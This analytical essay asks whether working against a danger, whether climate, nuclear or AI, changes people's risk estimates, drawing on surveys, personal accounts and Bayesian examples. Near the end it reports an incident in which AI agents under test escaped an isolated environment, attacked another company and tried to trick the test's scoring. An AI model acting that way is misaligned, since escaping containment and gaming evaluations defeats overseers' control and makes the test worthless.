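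Another line of research suggests why a sense of control might even raise estimates of risk. *Apocalypse Soon?* proposes that news of dire consequences threatens people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that they protect this belief by denying or discounting global warming. Two experiments supported this explanation. People can therefore be motivated to play down a danger that threatens everybody. But if they do so to avoid an intolerable thought, having something to do about the danger may make the thought easier to bear. Someone who had played down the danger because she felt helpless could join a campaign, feel less helpless, and admit that the danger was larger than she had said.

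The 2021 study offers some contrary evidence. In it, 161 adults in the UK watched a short video about the threat of climate change, and two of the three groups then watched a second video about what individuals or communities could do. These two groups became more convinced that such actions work, but not that they are easy to carry out, and they were no more committed to acting. The researchers' analysis suggested that the second video may also have weakened people's intentions by making action seem less urgent, which would cancel out the benefit of a stronger belief that the actions work.

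This comes close to showing that feeling able to act makes a shared danger seem smaller. However, a sense of urgency is different from an estimate of probability. People may feel less urgency because they have learned that others are already working on the problem, as Ruth did when she met her group. The second video also told success stories, which provide evidence about the danger as well as encouragement.

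Researchers running experiments of this kind find it hard to change efficacy beliefs at all. The same paper reviews earlier attempts. Hart and Feldman compared several messages with no message, and only two of 18 comparisons were statistically significant, one of which was a decrease. Another team raised people's efficacy beliefs with a video about how individual actions spread through larger systems, but found no effect when they repeated the experiment on a large scale.

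### Fear, hope and likelihood

Many climate studies measure distress or a general sense of threat, which can be mistaken for estimates of probability. In *Evidence for Motivated Control?*, Hanss, Ogunbode and colleagues (2025) used data from several countries and found that people with stronger negative emotions about climate change had stronger efficacy beliefs and took more action. A second study, in Germany, found the same pattern for worry. Both studies surveyed people once, and the researchers say experiments and longitudinal studies are still needed.

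*The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow* comes somewhat closer to the question about extinction, because it asked people to rate the future existential risk of the climate crisis. Their average rating was 4.50 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. People who rated the risk higher also identified more strongly as activists (a correlation of .39) and had more faith in what their group could achieve (.28). The correlation with belief in the value of their own participation was smaller (.19). These correlations are all positive, as in the nuclear surveys, but a rating of risk can combine how likely a disaster is with how terrible it would be.

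In the nuclear research, expecting war and being distressed about it did not always go together. Besides the survivalists, who expected a war and didn't worry, Fiske describes a group researchers called altruistic fatalists. They thought nuclear war quite possible and impossible to prevent, decided to work for the good of humanity in the meantime, and reported little anxiety. Powell reports in a master's thesis that Diamond and Bachman made a similar distinction in 1986, from surveys of American high school seniors. They used "nuclear concern" for frequent worry about the risk of war and "nuclear despair" for the expectation of annihilation, because the two followed different patterns in the students' answers.

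*A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* found that hope and distress about climate change can increase together. Activists and volunteers began with more distress about climate change than other young people. Over six months, taking action was associated with more hope, more social connection and better wellbeing. General psychological distress fell, but distress about climate change rose. The participants described setbacks and hostile reactions as well as friendship and a sense of purpose. It would therefore be unsafe to infer from their hope alone that they had come to think the danger smaller, or from their distress alone that they had come to think it greater.

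Bührle and Kimmerle (2021), in *Psychological Determinants of Collective Action for Climate Justice*, interviewed four people from student climate groups about how taking part had changed them. Their accounts suggested that taking part had strengthened their belief in what they could achieve, but also their fear and anger. The recollections of four people can't show how common this is.

### Estimates before and after

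None of these studies compares how likely people thought a climate disaster was before and after they joined a campaign. The closest is *Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action*, which tested whether six weeks of videos would lead non-activists to attend online climate events. Before and after the videos, participants rated the likelihood of consequences of climate change, such as water shortages around the world, on a scale from 1 to 7.

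Within six weeks, their ratings of how likely the danger was rose by 0.43 standard deviations. Their self-efficacy and belief in collective action also increased, while their emotional response hardly changed.

The videos probably explain most of this. In interviews, 40 participants pointed mainly to the videos' content, especially the information about extreme weather. A person who learns that floods are getting worse has good reason to raise her estimate of the risk. If a new sense of agency slightly lowered that estimate at the same time, the information could have hidden the effect. The participants had also been recruited to watch videos, which is a much smaller commitment than joining a group and helping to run its campaign.

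Later studies by some of the same researchers used lessons and activities instead of videos. In a controlled study of Italian university students, Castiglione, Brick and Esposito tried to strengthen 12 beliefs, attitudes and feelings associated with climate action. Ten increased, and six were still higher three months later. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* (Castiglione, Brick and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week course for 31 students in the Netherlands, with 27 more as a comparison group. Four of the 12 increased, as did advocacy and activism. A design like this could test whether involvement lowers estimates of risk if it included a fixed question about the probability of a particular disaster. The lessons would still have to avoid teaching anything new about the danger, which is difficult in a course about climate change.

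Longer and larger studies are possible. For *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action*, Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,427 supporters of climate action three times over a year to find what predicts intentions to protest. Faith in the group was among the predictors of conventional activism. Testing how people's estimates of risk change after they start protesting would also require following them over time, but with a different analysis.

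### Where the activists started

Darland's activists scored 4.5 points higher than the non-activists on the likelihood of nuclear war. That difference is the sum of two quantities that her survey could not separate:

$$\text{gap now} = \text{gap before joining} + \text{change since joining}$$

The last term means the activists' change minus any change among non-activists over the same period. Suppose that future activists had already been 7 points above everyone else when they joined. Then activism went with a fall of 2.5 points, as one would expect if a sense of control lowers estimates. If they had started only 2 points above, it went with a rise of 2.5. Both histories end with the same questionnaire results. (The starting gaps are made up, because nobody measured them.)

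The surveys of activists are therefore good evidence against the claim that people who campaign against a disaster think it less likely than other people do. They are much weaker evidence about whether campaigning changes how likely people think the disaster is.

Departures further skew surveys of current members. Members who decide that the danger was exaggerated, or that the cause is hopeless, have little reason to keep attending. Losing the first group raises the average estimate of the danger among those who remain, and losing the second raises their average perceived efficacy. A peace group could therefore come to have unusually alarmed and unusually confident members even if no member had become more alarmed or more confident after joining.

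Such a survey would not show that Ruth's estimate had fallen. A researcher who visited in November would record it as 20%. If the other hospital staff said 10% on average, he would correctly report that the activist was more pessimistic than her colleagues, but he would have no way of knowing that she had said 30% in March.

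## What AI safety workers and activists report

In February 2026, the organizers of a small summit on existential risk polled their guests, whom they describe as leaders and key thinkers in that field and in AI safety. (An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.) The poll asked how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment is before 2100. Fifty-nine guests let the organizers publish their answers, which had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. No one answered below 5%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

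The question did not mention AI, so answers could also cover pandemics and nuclear war. But most of the guests' written comments on it were about AI, and AI probably accounts for most of their estimates.

The word "disempowerment" also makes estimates harder to compare. One guest put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. In an online discussion of the results, a safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague who thinks a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover within ten years. The gap between extinction and loss of power is wider in AI Impacts' *Interview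 on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. The person interviewed, who works at a major AI company on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and of permanent disempowerment by then at 85%.

The table sets the summit beside two earlier surveys of people who work on AI risk and two broad surveys of AI researchers.

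| When | Who answered | Outcome | Number answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | AI safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 75 | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted | 44 | 30% | 40% |
| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
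| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 1,489 | 10% | 18% |
| February 2026 | Summit guests | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% | 34% |

Several organizations received both the 2020 and the 2021 survey, yet the average risk estimate was nearly twice as high in 2021, even though the 2020 question covered more by including deliberate misuse of AI. The difference is partly due to who replied. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the 2021 survey, and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer also worked there, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. Those five gave an average of 80%, while respondents from the AI company OpenAI gave 21%. In 2020, people also picked their answer from a list that started with the lowest option and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%,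 which may have made low answers seem normal. In 2021, they wrote in a number.

The three surveys of safety workers are not good evidence of a trend, because a handful of people from one pessimistic institute can change the average more than several years of events can.

Respondents to the 2021 survey also answered a rarer kind of question, about what work could achieve. They estimated how likely the future was to turn out drastically worse because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. In a note, they were told to compare our world with one that made a huge, civilization-wide effort. The mean answer was about 30%, not far below the 40% in the table, so on average they apparently thought that enough research could prevent much of the danger. They were pessimistic but believed in their kind of work, much like the anti-nuclear activists of the 1980s. The survey did not include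 a question about whether they expected anyone to make the effort.

### The wider field

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of its survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, reports that the results of the last round came out only in September 2026 and that the response rate was roughly one in ten. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter 25% or more. The typical summit guest was therefore about as worried as the most worried quarter of AI researchers.

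The researchers' median appears to have doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the 2023 median was either 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording. Recruitment had also changed before, from authors at two conferences in 2022 to authors at six publication venues in 2023. The rounds don't follow the same people, so the median could rise without any researcher changing their mind.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames its extinction question. If the objection is right, we should be less confident in all of these figures. But the objection does little to explain why safety workers give higher estimates, because the summit's organizers asked about much the same thing.

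The most recent poll measured plausibility instead of probability. Cybernews, a technology publication, questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Yet almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good. These views are compatible, and someone who estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe should probably hold both.

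High estimates at a summit on existential risk are unsurprising. A critic in the online discussion complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their agreement with particular ideas, and one organizer conceded that this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter pointed out that people who think human-level AI is very far away have little reason to make a career of AI safety. Researchers who worry mainly about present-day harms such as discrimination tend to call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend.

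The audience at the Harvard talk had a mean estimate of 50.5% before the speaker began, well above the summit guests' 34%. This gap is not good evidence that the people doing the work have become calmer than those who only hear about it, because the Harvard question, unlike the summit's, told people to disregard most outside restraint on AI companies. Kestin and Soares list that instruction among the likely reasons their audience's estimate was so far above that of AI researchers surveyed in 2023. They also mention that the audience had chosen to come and that AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

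### Who thinks AI can be controlled?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 people, compares safety researchers with others who work on AI. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) rather than giving probabilities. The table gives the average rating for five of the statements. Field defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

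| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
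| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers strongly disagreed that people overstate the risks, while the other two groups leaned slightly towards agreeing. The safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, because all nine that Field published match whole numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 rounded, for example). Most of these researchers had taken part in the fellowship during which Field ran the survey. The "industry" group covers engineers and researchers at any company that works on AI, so its answers can't be taken as the views of the staff who build the most powerful models.

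The statement about turning AIs off concerns control, and people who agreed with it also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field describes an outlook built around "AI as controllable tool." This resembles the finding that people who see more control over car crashes and illness see less danger from them. But the "we" in the statement is whoever runs the AI, or humanity in general, so a respondent could agree without believing that their own actions make any difference. Also, the seven people who worked on the danger for a living thought AI was hardest to control.

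Working on safety might teach people that an AI can't always be turned off. Field found that 15% of participants who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) thought one could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. Worry about AI could also lead people to read the research.

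Field also tested whether a short passage could change people's minds. After the first ratings, each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, including a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose a little, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the magazine article. The Harvard audience's views changed more after one talk. Field's participants all had training or professional experience in machine learning, so they may already have had settled views. The five-point scale would also have missed a small change in many of them.

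### Estimates without a starting point

Like the surveys of anti-nuclear activists, these don't include estimates from before people joined, so the high figures don't show whether their estimates fell afterwards.

The closest thing to evidence that estimates of risk have fallen is weak, and it concerns the field as a whole. In 2017, the researcher who ran the 2021 survey predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did so, or 58%. He attributed the difference partly to changes in the field and partly to his own overconfidence. Without a survey from 2017, we can't tell whether estimates fell or his prediction was wrong from the start. Even if the group's figure did fall, the reason could have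 been that new recruits were less alarmed than the founders.

### A volunteer, a campaign leader and a donor

Individuals sometimes describe how their own views changed, some in detail. These case reports can show that such changes happen, but not how often.

A longtime volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, gives the clearest account of relief. For about a year from March 2023, they grew more and more anxious about extinction. During that year they gave money, helped with projects and volunteered online, but felt they were holding back. After breaking down in tears one evening, they decided to start a local group in Phoenix, Arizona, although they were terrified of approaching strangers. Most strangers turned out to be nice. The volunteer now advises others that action is the antidote to anxiety, "because you are happening to it rather than the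 reverse."

This is a good lay description of felt agency, and the volunteer also reports some results. After a single meeting, a state representative drafted a bill on AI transparency, and a member of Congress who had earlier said that the United States must beat China told the volunteer he was interested in supporting a global AI treaty. The volunteer gives their own actions most of the credit. They are no longer anxious about the end of the world, only about things like preparing presentations.

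Yet they think it more likely than not that "we will all die soon." They describe their work as pursuing the few remaining chances of survival.

So one person can feel effective and much less afraid and still expect a catastrophe. The volunteer's estimate may still have fallen, since they give no figure for 2023, and someone who went from 90% to 60% would still think death more likely than not. The account suggests that the kind of involvement matters. The volunteer's anxiety rose during a year of donations and online work, and relief came only after they started organizing in person. Ruth, who went to meetings and worked on a letter with other people from the beginning, might have felt relief sooner.

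The woman who runs PauseAI's American organization, by contrast, writes that since switching into AI safety she has found it easy to become steadily more scared and more convinced that doom is near. In 2023 she put the chance of the worst outcomes, including extinction and the collapse of society, at about 20% to 40%. Later she felt it rising to "more like 60% by my feels." She attributes some of the rise to advances in AI and political events, but most of it to having felt scared and powerless every day in between.

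Her case comes closest to providing a pair of dated estimates, but it has obvious defects. She gave the first figure from memory when she wrote down the second. She doesn't say when she switched into the field, so both may date from after the switch. The later figure is for existential risk, which may not cover exactly the same outcomes as the earlier one. She also distrusts the later figure, since her post argues against inflated estimates and describes the lower one she acts on as more realistic.

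Her explanation is still relevant because she names powerlessness as a cause, which fits the idea that people give lower estimates of risk when they feel more able to affect the outcome. It doesn't fit the idea that involvement gives people that feeling, since she felt powerless while leading a national campaign. Joining apparently didn't give her that feeling, although it did for the volunteer in Phoenix. To learn how joining affects estimates, one would first have to know whether it makes people feel more able to affect the outcome.

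The third case is a man who had been concerned about AI for about a decade and explained in November 2024 why he now wanted to donate to work on AI policy. His P(doom) "hasn't really gone up," he wrote, but the threat had become more visceral, and he now thought AI was his most likely cause of death. He had previously avoided giving to the cause because he disliked it emotionally. He had also become more hopeful about policy work. He used to be even more pessimistic about it than about technical research, but now considered it the more promising of the two.

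Greater faith in policy should lower his estimate of the risk a little, if he expects the policies to pass. But he had lost faith in technical research over the same period, which should raise it, so the two effects may have cancelled out. He decided to donate to policy work first and then built a numerical model of its value. He says that if the model's results had contradicted his beliefs, he would have changed the model, and would have changed his beliefs only if he could find no reasonable way to make it fit. Given Gollwitzer's experiments, we would expect this of people who have already made a decision. It affected his judgment of which work was best, but there is no sign that it made extinction seem less likely to him.

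A fourth writer became calm without any sense of control. He says he is at peace even though he expects doom and believes nothing he does will prevent it, and he keeps working against it. He credits meditation and says he had to stop wanting the doom to go away. One sympathetic reader preferred fury because anger helps people band together, and the writer warned that outrage can spoil judgment. Neither suggests that a person's mood should change their estimate of the risk.

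### Why a fall might go unreported

Some of these four people report estimates that rose or stayed high, and the others give no earlier figure. This is poor evidence that estimates rarely fall, because someone who joins the field out of alarm, becomes reassured and returns to her old job has little reason to write a post about it for readers who are still alarmed.

People in the field could lower their estimates of risk because they find technical arguments for doing so convincing. In essays written for the 2026 summit, some guests argued that alignment may be solvable and that developers have largely dealt with the worrying signs in models trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a system for good results). Others replied that current models are meaningfully misaligned and that the same faults would be disastrous in more capable ones. Guests also disagreed about whether leaving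 alignment research to AI systems is a real strategy or just a hope. A guest who switched from the second view to the first would have a technical reason for a lower estimate, though other guests might call it wishful thinking.

Expected regulation is another reason for a lower estimate. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasts must already include the possibility that governments will ban or restrict AI. It would then be absurd to cite those forecasts as proof that restrictions are unnecessary. Similarly, a campaigner who lowers her estimate because she expects to win would be wrong to treat the lower figure as a reason to stop, since it depends on the campaign continuing.

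### People who work for the companies

Some of the best-known recent estimates of AI risk come from people who work for the companies building the technology. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, publicly backed him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%.

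Later accounts soon changed the deadline. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes that estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers and gives the period as "this decade," which has about four years left, though the article itself says "within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives the date as 2030. A reader who saw only the summary or Shendruk's version could think that Hubinger expects the danger much sooner than he said.

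Shendruk mainly objects that such numbers aren't based on data, and that a percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific. She is right that nobody has observed a series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The lack of data also makes it hard to revise an estimate. Unlike someone who has just been vaccinated, Hubinger has no formula for deciding whether a good year for alignment research should lower his estimate from 12% to 11% or to 6%. A change of mood could move such an estimate, and he and others would have difficulty noticing.

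Other prominent figures have given estimates in the same range. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk at up to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," which need not mean extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same week, expects humans to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Axios adds that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

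An employer's interests could bias these figures upward or downward. Skeptics suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing, since a product that might end the world must be powerful, and Hubinger posted weeks before the company was due to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Others called his post a blunder, which makes sense if the company benefits from reassuring people. Employees also have a more personal motive to keep their estimates low, because it is uncomfortable to be paid to build something they expect to kill everyone.

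The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed a series of interviews with current and former staff of the big AI companies. SMARTmania reports that one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk.

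Nanda's remark describes an efficacy belief. If everyone followed his rule, a company's safety team would keep only people who believe in its work, much as departures can leave a peace group unusually confident. Jeffrey Ladish, by contrast, left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* names others who have quit over safety, including Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in 2026.

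The companies make a similar argument. According to Down To Earth, they continue despite the danger because they expect great benefits, think they can only learn to make such systems safe by building them, and fear that a less responsible rival will build them first. The last reason implies that the world is safer with one's own company in the lead. An employee who believed this could reasonably give a lower estimate of risk than an outsider who didn't, but she could also have come to believe it because it lets her keep her job.

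The surveys can't settle which of these pressures is stronger. In 2021, risk estimates averaged 21% among respondents from OpenAI and 80% among those from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Employers may have influenced their staff, but optimists would also have been more likely to take a job at OpenAI. The Palisade interviews can't settle the question either. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and had released only 12 of 22 interviews when the article appeared. They acknowledge that members of safety teams are overrepresented and that those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say.

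### Colleagues and bad news

Some people also adjust the estimates they give to suit their listeners. In the discussion of the 2021 survey, one participant noticed that he had twice, without meaning to, given unusually low probabilities of powerful AI arriving soon to people he thought a high figure would put off. The writer of another comment felt uneasy about answering 65% in a survey when more reputable colleagues would probably say 10%. The writer gave their real estimate anyway, and thought the survey was anonymous.

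If this pressure were strong, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements do. Estimates in the 2021 survey were higher than most published ones, but a commenter pointed out that those in three earlier anonymous surveys were not. The 2021 answers might also have been higher because the survey's author was known to be pessimistic, as he himself suggested. A newcomer could therefore feel pressure to give a higher estimate in one group and a lower one in another. Ruth said 30% to a group she had just joined and 20% to people she had come to know. If she had simply picked up their usual figure, neither evidence nor a feeling of agency would explain the change.

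Working in the field also gives people a reason to favor high estimates. One commenter, who had done some AI-related work and expected to do more, admitted that higher estimates made that work seem more important. The head of PauseAI's American organization suggests a political motive as well. She thinks many of the field's long-standing members are libertarians who dislike regulation and can justify it only if AI is almost certain to be fatal. She considers a 5% chance of catastrophe enough to justify a pause, so she feels no need for a higher figure. A reader who had spent several years in the community outside the San Francisco Bay Area said this did not match his experience, in which people commonly say that even a 1% or 10% risk deserves to be taken very seriously. Both were generalizing from people they knew. The summit's figures fit the reader's account better, since half of the guests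 answered 25% or less and had still made careers of working on the problem.

The campaign leader blames her rising sense of doom on daily exposure to alarming material. She compares it to living on a drip of fear and suspects that it affects others who have been in the field longer than she has. The experimental evidence is mixed. One talk raised the Harvard audience's estimates by several points, but Field's passages barely changed experts' estimates. Neither resembles reading about AI every working day for years.

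That reading is also informative. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick it. The incident gave AI safety workers a better reason than a bad mood to raise their estimates of risk that month. It gave the same reason to anyone else who heard about it, and many outsiders did because it was widely reported. Outsiders are much less likely to have heard about smaller failures, or about a safety technique that worked. Whether a safety worker's estimate drifts too high or too low could depend on which of these her colleagues talk about more.

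## How to tell evidence from a feeling of agency

Ruth's estimate fell from 30% to 20% between March and November. We can calculate how large each possible cause would have to be to produce that fall. All the inputs below, including Ruth's two figures, are assumptions, and the real values could be very different.

### What she would have to have learned

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest with odds. A 30% chance of catastrophe means odds of 3 to 7, and a 20% chance means odds of 2 to 8. The rule is:

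$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if catastrophe comes})}{P(\text{evidence if it does not})}$$

For Ruth's odds of catastrophe to fall from 3:7 to 2:8, whatever she learned must be 12/7, or about 1.7, times as likely if no catastrophe comes as it is if one does.

A summer of reading could provide that. Suppose Ruth reads that a new method for catching deceptive AI systems has passed an independent test. If she thinks the chance of such a result was 60% in a world that avoids catastrophe and 35% in a world that doesn't, the ratio is 1.7 and her estimate of the risk should fall to 20%. Three weaker findings, each 1.2 times as likely if no catastrophe comes, would have almost the same effect, provided they are independent. But a paper, a newsletter item about it and a friend's enthusiasm for it are all one finding. If Ruth counts one of these weaker findings three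 times, her estimate will fall to 20% instead of about 26%.

She also shouldn't have expected in March that her reading would reassure her, because her estimate should already have included what she expected to learn. If she thought there was an even chance that the summer's papers would lower her estimate from 30% to 20%, she should have thought there was an equal chance that they would raise it to 40%. If she can't describe any finding that would have raised it to 40%, she was probably reading for comfort.

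### What her own work could do

Now suppose that the fall came from the work itself, and that 5,000 people together have cut the risk by 10 percentage points. An equal share is:

$$\frac{10 \text{ points}}{5{,}000} = 0.002 \text{ points}$$

That is one chance in 50,000. Equal shares are a crude assumption, since a few people probably achieve far more than the rest. But even if Ruth were a hundred times as effective as the average member, her share would be only 0.2 percentage points.

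With about 8 billion people alive, even a share of 0.002 percentage points, which cuts the chance of extinction by one in 50,000, saves 160,000 lives on average. Ruth could therefore have an excellent reason to give up her evenings and almost no reason to revise her estimate because of them. Someone who feels that her work matters enormously may be right, but she may then wrongly expect it to change the estimate by a large amount.

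The whole group's 10-point effect could justify Ruth's new estimate, but not if she already expected it when she said 30%, because that figure would already include it. If she first heard of the 5,000 in April, she should lower her estimate.

### How a feeling could slip into the calculation

People who work on a danger often split their estimate according to whether their own approach succeeds. Tom, another hypothetical person, is developing a method for finding hidden goals in AI systems. He puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if the method works and 25% if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that it works:

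$$\text{risk} = p \times 5\% + (1 - p) \times 25\%$$

When he starts, he thinks *p* is 20%, which gives a total risk of 21%. A year later he thinks *p* is 50%, which gives a total risk of 15%. His estimates of how dangerous AI is with his method and without it haven't changed.

Tom's feeling of agency could easily have raised *p*. He spent his first months stuck and alone, and now he has a good team and something to show every week. He can feel that the project is going well. But for the method to "work" in his formula, it also has to be ready in time, AI companies have to use it, and it has to catch the systems that matter. Nobody has measured the chance of that, so his estimate could simply reflect his good mood.

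The formula also makes the change look smaller than it is. Raising *p* from 20% to 50% moves the odds of success from 1:4 to 1:1. To justify that, Tom needs evidence that he would be four times as likely to see if the method will work as if it won't. But total risk falls from 21% to 15%, which looks like a modest adjustment. Evidence bearing directly on catastrophe would justify a fall of that size with a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

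Tom's 5% is also suspect. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports three studies, one with medical professionals and two with undergraduates. People neglected other possible causes of an effect when they reasoned from a cause to the effect, but not when they reasoned from the effect back to its cause. Tom reasons forward from his method, so he may overlook catastrophes that it would not prevent.

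He can check this by reasoning backward. His figures imply that at most 5 of the original 21 points of risk come from causes his method can't prevent. Suppose he imagines that a catastrophe has happened, asks what caused it, and decides there is an even chance that people deliberately misused an AI with no hidden goals. Then his method can't prevent about 10.5 of the 21 points, and the risk if it works can't be as low as 5%. If that risk is 10.5%, raising *p* to 50% lowers the total only to about 17%.

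### Joining at the most alarmed moment

Ruth's estimate could also have fallen without any evidence, achievement or feeling of agency. Suppose some people's estimates vary from week to week and are 10%, 20% and 30% equally often, so their average is 20%. If they join a group only in weeks when their estimate is 30%, the group will record 30% for every new member. Eight months later the members will average 20% again, as they would have if they hadn't joined.

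This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. It can happen even if people don't join only at the peak. Suppose people have a 1% chance of joining in a week when their estimate is 10%, a 2% chance when it is 20%, and a 6% chance when it is 30%. New members' estimates will average 25.6% and later fall by 5.6 points.

People could also join at an unusually hopeful moment, and their estimates would then tend to rise afterwards. Keys considered both possibilities in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, which compared people before and after four-day workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. People might come because they feel stuck, or because they feel ready for a challenge. He polled the staff without telling them why, and on average they leaned slightly towards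 thinking that participants arrived at a high point. He also noted that many had signed up months ahead, which gave them time to return to normal before the first survey. Ruth joined a week after the talk that alarmed her, so she had much less time to return to normal before her March estimate.

### When agency is a good reason

A feeling of agency is a good reason to lower a risk estimate to the extent that one's decisions change the outcome. Suppose the head of an AI company puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and attributes 4 of those percentage points to one project. If she cancels the project and no rival takes it up, she should lower her estimate to 16%. Her employees can do the same when they hear the news.

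People confuse decisions that change a risk with decisions that only indicate something about it. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose actions that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. In one experiment, 38 students held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. The researchers told some that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a long life, and told others that tolerating it for less time was. The students tended to change how long they tolerated the cold in the direction they were told was a good sign, although doing so wouldn't make them live longer.

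The other experiment used an imaginary election. Some students learned that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out, and others that it would depend on voters with no party. A single supporter's vote had the same effect in both cases, yet more students said they would vote when the result depended on supporters' turnout. A supporter can think that if she votes, people like her are probably voting too, and then act as though her vote would make them vote. Quattrone and Tversky call this the voter's illusion.

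Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, explain such mistakes by the difference between intervening and observing. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but someone who pushes the needle down has learned nothing about the weather. Their experiments with a dot-tracking task supported the idea that people misread their own actions as evidence only when the situation is vague enough to let them. It is very unclear how much an evening's work helps prevent human extinction, so people may easily make this mistake there.

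Ruth could fall for a version of the voter's illusion. A talk alarmed her, an ordinary bookkeeper, enough to make her think of joining a group, and that is some evidence of growing public concern. But if she then goes to meetings partly because going makes the movement feel larger, she is influencing the sign she uses to judge its size. The number of other people in the room is better evidence anyway, and once she has counted them, her own presence adds just one person to the total.

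### Can resolve justify believing that one will succeed?

Some philosophers think it is acceptable for a person trying to achieve something to be more confident of success than the evidence supports. *Self-Verifying Beliefs (James)* collects passages in which William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, argues that in some cases "faith creates its own verification." His example is a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. If he believes he can make it, he will jump well, and if he doubts it, he may hesitate and fall.

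James is right that confidence can help, but its effect is limited. Suppose that confident climbers land safely 80% of the time and frightened ones 50% of the time. The climber should try to be confident, but once he is, he should put his chance of landing safely at 80%, not 100%. The same reasoning justifies almost no change in Ruth's estimate, because even if confidence doubled what she achieved, it would cut the risk by only another 0.002 points.

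James was partly answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who thought it was always wrong to believe something without enough evidence. *Is it ever ok to believe something without sufficient evidence?* retells Clifford's story of a shipowner who persuades himself that his ship is seaworthy and lets it sail. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds the owner responsible for the deaths. The owner could have had the ship inspected but relied on his confidence instead. A campaigner who becomes sure of winning could similarly neglect her campaign.

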